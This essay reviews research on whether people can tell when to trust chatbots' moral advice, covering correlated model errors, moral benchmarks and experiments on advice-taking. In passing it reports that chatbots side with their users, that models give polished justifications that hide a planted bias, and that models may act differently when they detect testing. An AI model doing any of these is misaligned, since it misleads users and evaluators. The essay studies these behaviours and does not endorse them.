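Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman was wrong to dismiss followers. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that, on Coady's view, a follower may have chosen well whom to follow. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a later book by Coady, finds this persuasive. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues deserve trust, so the majority's opinion is still some evidence.

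Coady is right that such followers add evidence. Suppose a novice thinks A is equally likely to be a genuine expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a pretender, who is right 50% of the time. The novice should then be 70% confident in A's claim. B cannot judge the claim, but looks into A's background and would follow 80% of genuine experts and 20% of pretenders. When the novice learns that B follows A, the probability that A is genuine rises from 50% to 80%, and the novice's confidence in the claim rises to 82%.

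But Goldman's own formula gives the same answer. True claims come more often from genuine experts, so B is more likely to go along with A when the claim is true (59%) than when it is false (30%). From the novice's point of view, then, B is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection shows that a follower's agreement can count as evidence, but it does not refute Goldman's condition.

Barnett adds that the evidence in such cases comes from the follower's good opinion of the expert, and the matching answer provides no more. Suppose an onlooker already knew that Chad had checked Beth's reliability and approved of it. The onlooker would have just as much reason to trust Beth's answer if Chad had been ill and missed the exam.

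The objection is also weaker when followers choose whom to follow by watching one another. In what economists call an information cascade, people copy earlier choices even when their own information favours a different one, so a large following may rest on the judgement of the first few people in it. Coady uses this research to explain what is right in Goldman's view.

Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence when they defer to one another, even if they choose carefully whom to follow. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and can see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. In one version, the scientists rely on their own tosses. In another, they also move their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records. The second community ended up less accurate,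 and its most trusted members were less reliably the most accurate ones, because everyone settled too early on the opinions of a few. This is only a simple model, but it gives a reason to discount a consensus that experts reached by deferring to one another.

On moral questions, Coady's defence of followers depends on their being able to recognise a good moral adviser, but the credentials problem is that they can't. A chatbot's popularity shows that many people like its advice, but they may like it more for its politeness than for its moral judgement. Coady denies that anyone could be a moral expert, because he thinks morality is too vast and amorphous a subject. Alexandra objects that history and law are vast too.

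### Asking the same model again

Advisers can be dependent without any contact between them. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people, who may never have met, judge it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with one another. On Barnett's account, further matching opinions add no evidence when someone who knew how the advisers worked could have predicted their agreement with certainty.

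Wright remarks that consulting ten identical experts is like checking the same evidence ten times. The same applies to asking one chatbot the same question ten times. The answers may vary, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, but they all come from the same model.

Suppose a model favours the right answer on 75% of yes-or-no moral questions, and gives the answer it favours 90% of the time. One run is then right 70% of the time. If ten runs all produce a yes, the user can be almost sure that the model favours yes, but the answer it favours is right only 75% of the time. So ten matching answers justify 75% confidence, and more matching answers would not raise it.

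Repeating the question does help show whether a verdict is stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on four models, using dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers gave a model the same dilemma three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. Without this check, a user could mistake random variation for a difference of opinion. Two runs of the model in the example above would contradict each other on 18% of questions.

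### Different models, similar mistakes

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of public text and adjust them by similar methods, so consulting models from different companies may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the models' mistakes are, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Because good models agree when they are right, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

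On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often, by about two points on one leaderboard and seven on the other, so consulting a model from a different company is a weak safeguard. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

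How much a novice can infer from two models' agreement depends on how often they fail on the same questions, as well as how often they choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they both give is right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint mistakes, the figure falls only to 90%. If each also misses 80% of the questions the other misses, it falls to 82%.

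*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives more recent evidence of both problems. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 advisers were each right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions but made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the legal questions, but a person who did not know the law could not have told which one.

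Asking one chatbot to check another's answer runs into the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others and found that the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The overrating was especially noticeable for models from the marker's own company. So a chatbot checking another's moral advice may miss most of the mistakes because it would have made them itself.

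### Agreement on moral questions

These measurements require an answer key. Without one for disputed moral questions, researchers can only compare what different models say.

AI models often reach different verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas, although each model was internally consistent. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) suggests that models disagree because companies train and adjust them differently. He also had four models sort 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum into 70 categories of problem. All four chose the same category for only 17.8% of the posts. In one of the other posts, a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups said her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model classed this as a violation of her boundaries, while the others chose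 neutral labels such as family conflict. With 70 categories, some of this disagreement was probably over wording, but some was over whether anyone was doing harm.

The advice itself was much more uniform. All four models tended to validate the person's feelings, hedge, and suggest reflection or a conversation. The forum's top-rated comments contained about five times as much language urging action as language offering sympathy or affirmation, while the models' advice contained about four times as much sympathetic or affirming language as language urging action. On 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving the relationship, the models recommended leaving about half as often as the commenters did. This does not show that the models were wrong, since the forum's voting system rewards bluntness, as van Nuenen points out. He also chose small, cheap models, and larger ones may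 advise differently.

Models also give a narrow range of reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and model verdicts and explanations for 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% of those in the human ones. Two chatbots that reach opposite verdicts may therefore be weighing the same few considerations differently, and both may leave out something a person would have raised.

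Models that often disagree in their verdicts may still share many mistakes, so low agreement does not establish that they are independent. Suppose two chatbots both draw on a body of writing that favours the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no moral questions. Each company's adjustments then reverse the answer on 20% of questions, chosen at random and separately for each chatbot. The chatbots will contradict each other on 32% of questions. Yet both will be wrong on 22%, compared with 14% if they were equally accurate and fully independent. A yes from one chatbot justifies 62% confidence, and a yes from both justifies 68%. Agreement among any number of similar chatbots could never justify more than 70%, because it is evidence only of what the common source favours.

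Real models are not this simple, and companies do not adjust them at random. Some adjustments may correct mistakes in the common source, which would make agreement between models from different companies stronger evidence.

### What to make of agreement and disagreement

If all ten of the woman's chatbots told her to speak to her sisters, she should be somewhat more confident in that advice than if only one had. How much more depends on how predictable their advice was. Suppose chatbots as a group recommend talking in 90% of cases where talking is right, and also in 70% of cases where firmer action is right. If she starts from even odds, their joint advice to talk should raise her confidence in talking only to 56%. Their joint advice to take firmer action should raise her confidence in that to 75%, because they give it less readily. So the advice chatbots give most readily is usually the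 weakest evidence, even when they all give it.

The chatbots also all rely on the woman's account. If she forgot to mention that her brother had given up his job to care for their father, all ten would judge the case without that fact, and consulting ten more would not help. Nor would it help if her wording showed which answer she hoped for, since chatbots tend to side with their users.

If moral questions have right answers, she can use the chatbots' disagreements, but not their agreements, to set an upper limit on their reliability. Two chatbots that contradict each other on 32% of yes-or-no questions can be right at most 84% of the time on average, since one of them is wrong each time they disagree. They may be much less reliable than that, as the pair in the example were.

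When the chatbots disagree, she should first ask each one again, in case one of the answers was a fluke. If they still disagree, she could ask each chatbot which facts would change its advice. One might be assuming that her father never agreed to the transfers, which she may be able to check in old letters or with his solicitor. If they agree on the facts and differ only in how much weight they give to honesty or to her brother's work, asking more chatbots will not settle the matter. Going with the majority could also mislead her, because five models with similar training against one with different training may be closer to an even split than to a majority.

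An adviser with different knowledge would help more. Wright argues that groups of experts catch more mistakes when their members have different skills and background knowledge, because each can raise objections the others would miss. An old friend of the father might remember how he felt about being looked after, and whether he used to pay his son for other jobs. If five chatbots favoured telling the sisters and this friend did not, the woman would have closer to two opinions than six, and only the friend's would come from someone who had known her father.

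## Tests of AI moral judgement: can they supply a track record?

If the woman knew how often each chatbot had been right before, she would have little reason to count how many agreed. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence, since it takes no expertise to see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A novice who has watched an astronomer predict ten eclipses correctly also has good reason to believe her about things he can never check, such as how far away a star is.

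A novice's inference from answers he can check to answers he can't works only if the same ability produced both. An astronomer works out both eclipse dates and the distances of stars by careful observation and calculation, so success at one is evidence of competence at the other. Someone who had copied ten eclipse dates out of an almanac would have just as good a record without knowing how far away any star was.

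No one will ever be able to check whether the woman should have told her sisters, but parts of the advice can be checked. A chatbot might predict that her brother will stop the transfers if she speaks to him alone, and she will find out within a month or two. People can also watch how life goes for those who follow an adviser, as the villagers did, though that method has the problems already described. The recommendation itself remains esoteric, in Goldman's term. Researchers who test AI systems on moral questions have mostly avoided this problem by scoring the answers against other people's opinions.

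### Answer keys made of opinions

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers or experts. Nearly all used fixed sets of questions, from eight cases in medical ethics to more than 97,000 versions of the trolley problem. The early question sets are now mainly of historical interest, as is Delphi, a system built to reproduce ordinary people's verdicts on everyday acts. By 2022 models were scoring above human level on some of these question sets, but Albrecht and colleagues could reverse their verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content.

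Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of marking models against public opinion. He gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. The public's answers came from the Moral Machine, an earlier project that collected 40 million human decisions on such cases. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of nine factors, including age, number of people, social status and physical fitness, influenced each model's choices, and how far the results were from the public's. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger.

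Takemoto describes the trend as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement. But the score measures how closely a model's preferences match those of the people who played the Moral Machine. A model can therefore improve its score by favouring fit people over fat ones, and people of high status over people of low status, exactly as much as the players did, which few people would call better judgement.

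Snoswell and colleagues object to the whole method. They argue that, except in extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so testers have no established truth to mark answers against. A majority vote does not solve this, because majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three people agree that the brother did wrong only if two things are true: his father never agreed to the transfers, and taking the money without agreement was wrong despite all the care he gave.

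| | The father never agreed | Taking it without agreement was wrong | The brother did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A chatbot that reasoned correctly from the majority answers on the two conditions would lose a mark on the conclusion.

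Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike and its mistakes are understandable. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. The test would be useful because it would catch a chatbot that advised the woman to take the father's savings for herself. But both of her chatbots would pass it, so she would still have to choose between them.

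### Finding the facts that matter

Most test cases are short and contain few irrelevant details, whereas people who ask for advice tend to tell long stories full of them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that such test cases make models look better at moral judgement than they are, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the relevant facts.

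In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 dilemmas from published collections. They all had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

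The second experiment used 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new judges compared the results. The table shows how often judges would prefer each model's list of relevant features to a lay person's, calculated from the study's statistical estimates. "No clear difference" means chance could explain the gap.

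| Model | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Three of the six models were now worse than lay people at spotting the morally relevant features, and none was better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting those features. Models and lay people were about equal at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so the models' weakness was mainly in spotting the relevant features.

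The reversal is real but modest, and parts of the design may have affected it. For each scenario the researchers kept only the best of several human answers, so the models were compared with better answers than the average person would give. The researchers also used GPT-4o to rewrite the scenarios, which may have helped GPT-4o. On average, 73% of the judges sided with the majority on a given comparison, but with eight or nine judges per comparison, random guessing would produce about 64%. Companies have since replaced all six models.

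The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at this, or they may be better and the judges, who were members of the public, could not tell. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it relied on novices to recognise expertise.

The finding still matters to the woman, because she is likely to write the chatbots a long, upset message. Between a complaint about Christmas and a description of the care rota, she might mention that her father always insisted on paying anyone who helped him. A chatbot that would reason well about that fact in a summary could overlook it in the message. She can check whether it has by asking which facts its advice depends on.

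### Marking the reasons

Other researchers mark a model's reasons as well as its verdict. For MoReBench, Chiu and colleagues had professional philosophers write 10 to 30 marking criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, then used an automated judge to check which criteria a model's answer met. The best models met about 60–75% of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result understates the models' ability, since no sensible answer to a dilemma mentions everything that might bear on it. They asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89% of what the philosophers had included, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4's schemes covered 88%, compared with 68%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's rule that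 criteria should be general. When they rewrote those schemes, the models' scores rose by about 18 points.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they then counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' schemes and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. This is good evidence that models of 2026 can identify a very wide range of moral considerations, wider than a single philosopher is likely to write down for one case.

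The result is weaker evidence that the models reason well about these considerations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a small model can nearly match the best ones, the task may mostly reward long lists. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which considerations were unique to one side, and its own schemes had the largest advantage, more than four to one. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a sound answer. The woman could reasonably use a chatbot as a checklist, but her difficulty was weighing the items on it.

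Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested something closer to weighing. They divide moral advice into two steps. An adviser first turns an abstract value into a rule for the situation, then checks whether a proposed act satisfies the rule. In one example, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient die. The value of sanctity yields the rule "uphold the sanctity of life", and helping the patient die would break it.

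Every model tested did worse at deriving the rule than at applying it. When models had to write out the reasoning themselves, Gemma 3 12B produced acceptable derivations 80% of the time and acceptable applications 98% of the time, compared with 47% and 90% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures are rough because another model marked the answers, and in trials it agreed with human markers only about three-quarters of the time. The tests did not include commercial models or models that reason at length before answering.

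The gap makes sense in the woman's case. Loyalty could mean speaking to her brother before anyone else, or protecting her father's money from him. Once she has settled on one meaning, she can easily see which act fits it. Her two chatbots seem to disagree about what loyalty means, which is the step where the models were weaker. Marking is also least reliable at that step, because the human markers could only rate each derivation from "unconvincing" to "convincing".

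### Asking a model about its values

A quicker test would be to give the chatbot a questionnaire about its moral values and predict its advice from the answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tried this with 17 models. One of their questionnaires measures how much a person values care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity, with items such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." They then asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and scored how far the advice favoured each value.

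The questionnaire scores did not predict the advice, and correlations between the two were weakly positive or negative. Models that scored lower on sexism and racism tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but filled reference letters for women with praise for their warmth. Many models also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which should make no difference.

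With so few models, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the study might have missed a moderate link. It also used only one practical task for each questionnaire. Even so, the woman should not choose between the chatbots by asking how much each one values honesty.

### The facsimile problem

A model can give a good moral answer by imitating moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities, called this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them right. A news article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision where the difference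 would matter.

Even if the woman only wants a correct answer, it matters to her why the chatbot's past answers were right, because she needs to know how it will do on a question nobody has tested. If they were right because it picked out what was morally important, it will probably do so again. If they were right because they resembled answers in its training data, it may fail when a case looks familiar but differs in some important way. Her own case would be like this if her father had agreed to the transfers before he became ill.

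Reading the model's explanation does not settle which kind it is. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a question and the model gave a respectable justification for the biased answer without mentioning the bias. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared what 13 models wrote with what they chose. Some gave justifications typical of mature moral thinkers for choices that such thinkers would not make. The paper suggests that training teaches models to sound like these people without the development that led people to reason that way. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

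People are also quick to see a mind behind fluent language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

Lazar is less worried by this problem. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he says he thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He is aware of the models' failures, having taken part in the studies by Kilov and by Snoswell. He invites readers to put any moral problem to one of the best models, with its reasoning switched on, and predicts that the answer will almost always be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. As a professor of philosophy, he is well placed to judge the answers. A novice who tries the test learns only whether the answer seems sophisticated and sensible to her.

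### What full marks would show

If a chatbot gets a perfect score on a moral test whose answers everybody accepts, it may be a good moral judge, or it may only be giving whatever answers the testers would give.

Suppose the woman thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a poor adviser, a copier or a good judge. A poor adviser answers 70% of accepted questions correctly, while the copier and the good judge answer all of them correctly. On disputed questions, the poor adviser is right 50% of the time, the copier 60% and the good judge 85%. The chatbot then answers 20 accepted questions, all correctly.

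| | Chance of full marks | Probability before the test | Probability after the test | Accuracy on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor adviser | 0.08% | 33% | 0.04% | 50% |
| Copier | 100% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Good judge | 100% | 33% | 50% | 85% |

The test has been useful because it has almost ruled out the poor adviser. Her confidence in the chatbot's answer to a disputed question should rise from 65% to about 72%. Even a thousand more questions of the same kind would not raise it further, because the copier and the good judge are equally likely to get full marks (a likelihood ratio of 1).

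If a test's answer key contains mistakes, a very high score counts against the chatbot because it suggests that the chatbot repeats them. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions. A chatbot that always gave the accepted answer would score 100, while one that always judged correctly would score 95. Nobody could tell from the scores that the second chatbot was better, because anyone who knew which five answers were wrong would already have corrected the key.

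The eclipse test avoids both problems because the result depends on whether the eclipse happens as predicted. Someone who copies dates from an almanac may still pass, but a better astronomer than the almanac's author would score higher whenever the almanac was wrong.

A defender of these tests could fairly answer that a chatbot that copies sensible people is a decent adviser. It would help the man who thinks sons may take what they like from their parents, and anyone else whose judgement is worse than the testers'. But the woman can't treat a high score as grounds for trusting the chatbot on a question that would divide the testers.

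A novice could use an AI's record on accepted moral questions to judge its advice on disputed ones if skill carried over between them, as an astronomer's skill at predicting eclipses carries over to other questions about stars. The evidence for this is discouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than lay people at finding the relevant facts in published dilemmas, but the worst of all those tested at finding them in new scenarios. If success on tidy cases does not predict success on untidy ones, it is a poor guide to cases where people agree on the facts and still disagree about what is right.

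### Partial remedies

Consistency is the easiest thing to test without an answer key, and researchers tested it in 28 of Snoswell's 69 papers. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues, who shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% by adding irrelevant emotional details. If a chatbot reverses its verdict on 30% of yes-or-no questions when nothing relevant has changed, it is right at most 85% of the time on average, by the same arithmetic that applies to two chatbots that disagree.

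Consistent advice can still be wrong. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* even treats the models' consistency as a warning sign, because they reasoned in nearly the same style about every dilemma, and people do not. A better test would also change a fact that does matter, such as whether the father had agreed, and check whether the advice changed. Deciding which facts matter takes some moral judgement, but usually an easy kind that novices have.

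Unfamiliar cases, like those in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, can reveal that a model has memorised the answers, but not that it has absorbed the testers' general outlook, which it can apply to new cases as readily as to old ones. Pressing a model on its reasons might reveal this. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* puts critical questions to each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should break down when a particular inference is challenged. This seems more promising than marking the first answer, although a fluent model can presumably imitate replies to objections too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) looks for structural conditions that any competent moral agent would have to meet, whatever its values, rather than comparing a model's answers with human ones. Even a well-designed test may mislead,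 because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Predictions about consequences are the part of moral advice most like predictions of eclipses. Testers could ask a chatbot how people will react to a confession, or whether a family will still be speaking in a year, and check the answers later. The woman can do this on a small scale. If a good forecaster gets 80% of such questions right and a poor one gets 60%, and she starts out 50% confident that her chatbot is a good one, five correct predictions out of five should raise her confidence to 81%. Galatolo and colleagues included the forecasting of consequences in their model of a moral assistant, but they assumed that any current AI model could do it and tested only the other steps, so they left out the one part of moral advice on which a chatbot could have built an ordinary track record.

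Someone who is excellent at predicting how people will react might still be a bad moral adviser, as a successful confidence trickster is. Knowing which of her two chatbots forecasts better would help the woman most if they disagreed about how her sisters would take the news, and least if they disagreed only about whether the sisters had a right to know.

Testers could also wait to see which judgements people come to accept. A society can take generations to change its mind, as over slavery, but individuals change theirs faster. Suppose researchers asked 100 people what they should do about a dilemma, asked them again a year later, and found that 20 had changed their minds. A chatbot that echoed first reactions would match 80 of the later judgements. One that matched 95, using only what people knew at the start, would have correctly predicted at least 15 of the 20 changes.

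This would be real evidence, and it should matter to anyone who expects to judge better after reflection, as Lohmar thinks most people do. But people often come to approve of whatever they did, and a chatbot could learn from its training data what people typically regret without understanding why. Researchers would also have to use people who had not consulted the chatbot, since it might have persuaded those who had.

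## Experiments on how people rate and follow AI moral advice

No chatbot has a track record on disputed moral questions, so people who consult one must judge it by something else. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to rate advice or choose between advisers, and by measuring whether advice changes their judgements. People usually say they trust AI advisers less than human ones, but they seem to follow both about equally.

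### Ratings of unlabelled advice

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a group of 68 students. They did not tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

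Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, but did not find them more compassionate. The effect was statistically large (r = 0.64), meaning that participants favoured GPT-4 quite consistently, though not by much. On trustworthiness, the average participant chose GPT-4's passage about one and a half more times than the student's in every ten pairs.

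Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist, is a much more demanding comparison than students on an introductory course. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. However, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) write in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. To avoid this problem, they tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would not decide the ratings.

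In a pilot study, some participants rated single pieces of advice from GPT-4 or Appiah for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The two sets of ratings did not differ detectably. Other participants saw both answers and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall (59.6% among members of the public and 51.3% among MBA students).

The researchers also recruited pastors, a rabbi and academics with expertise in ethics. Their opinion could matter more than the public's, because Goldman listed appraisals by such people among a novice's sources of evidence. They preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them compared the two answers. With the margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the experts might have clearly preferred either adviser.

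The raters were also judging usefulness, and a reader can find advice useful even if it is wrong. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its broad training, which let it find a "cultural average". If so, GPT-4 did well partly because its advice was close to what most readers already thought. An adviser that only copied the opinions of sensible people would get the same high ratings.

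### What the AI label changes

The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues tested how people react to advice they know comes from an AI system. The researchers divided 642 members of the public into three groups and gave each person five of the 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT | 27% |
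| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 47% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 54% |

Meincke and colleagues had expected people to become more willing to take AI advice after seeing how good it was. The rise from 27% to 47% fits this, but the question also changed. The first group said whom they would prefer to get advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The researchers acknowledge that the change of wording may explain some of the rise. The second and third groups can be compared more directly, since both answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered the share of people who chose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

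For four of the 20 dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, whereas GPT-4 was more abstract. People may therefore value directness, even though direct advice can be wrong.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, measured how labelling an adviser as human or artificial affects trust. In two experiments, each with about 1,000 people in the UK, participants read recommendations about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. The justifications were identical whether the adviser was described as human or artificial. Participants trusted the human adviser more and were more willing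 to rely on that adviser on other issues. They also said they would blame a person more for following the AI's advice, which gives people a reason to be wary of admitting that they followed it.

The more participants agreed with a human adviser on one problem, the more they expected to agree with that adviser on a different one, but for AI advisers the relationship was reversed. Myers and Everett suggest that people treat good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. That suspicion would be reasonable if AI advisers were less consistent than human ones. But participants could not have learned this from the experiment, so they must have already expected it. This expectation would make it harder for a good AI adviser to build a reputation from its answers.

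### What earns an adviser trust

Participants in these two experiments gave their own view of each dilemma before reading any advice, so Myers and Everett could check how much trust depended on agreement. Agreement predicted trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was labelled human or AI. The standardised coefficients, which measure the strength of a relationship, were between 0.48 and 0.63 for agreement and between 0.14 and 0.32 for having a human adviser. The two are not strictly comparable, because agreement varied by degrees and the label had only two values, but the difference is large.

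These people judged an adviser by whether it shared their opinion, which novices, as Goldman defines them, cannot do. Most participants had their own view, so they were not novices in his sense. But the woman with two chatbots also had a first reaction, and if she behaves as they did, she will trust whichever chatbot confirms it. A chatbot could therefore gain users' trust by siding with them, even if it doesn't deserve it.

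People also trusted an adviser less for recommending that someone kill one person as a means of saving several, even after Myers and Everett controlled for the participant's own opinion. They expected AI advisers to give such advice more often than human ones. They may be partly right, since *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's answers to two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. But whether utilitarian advice is a sign of a bad adviser depends on whether utilitarianism is wrong.

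In a further experiment with 377 people, Myers and Everett tested how people react to consistency in moral advisers. In the main scenario, an armed man tells James that he must kill a colleague at random, or a bomb will kill the five others in the building. Participants saw what four advisers recommended in this case and in two variations. One variation replaced James with a woman called Julie, and the other put 1,000 people in danger instead of five.

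| Adviser | James, five others | Julie, five others | James, 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always against killing | No | No | No |
| Always for killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes with the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Changes with the name | No | Yes | No |

People had the least trust in the adviser whose advice changed with the name, which is sensible, since nothing of moral importance had changed. They had the most trust in the adviser who was always against killing. They trusted the adviser whose advice changed with the numbers less, although on average they agreed with both about equally. So they seem to have penalised this adviser for responding to a difference that many people would consider relevant. Similarly, a chatbot would be right to advise the woman differently on learning that her father had agreed to the transfers, but some users might trust it less for doing so.

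### Whether advice changes people's judgements

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people answers that ChatGPT had given about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Because ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent, some participants read an argument for the sacrifice and others read one against it. Each participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. The study had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, an article by the Bavarian research institute bidt.

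Participants tended to agree with whatever advice they read. The researchers, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users judgment more than people think*, said that knowing the advice came from a chatbot did not protect participants from its influence. The same text had a similar effect when the researchers attributed it to a human moral adviser.

Most people did not notice the influence. In Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a summary for journalists, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answer. Only 67% said the same about other people, according to The Decoder. Participants were also asked what they would have answered without the advice, and one of the researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that these answers also differed depending on which advice the person had read. So people could not work out afterwards what they would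 have thought on their own. Someone who wants to know later whether a chatbot changed their mind would need to write down their view before asking it.

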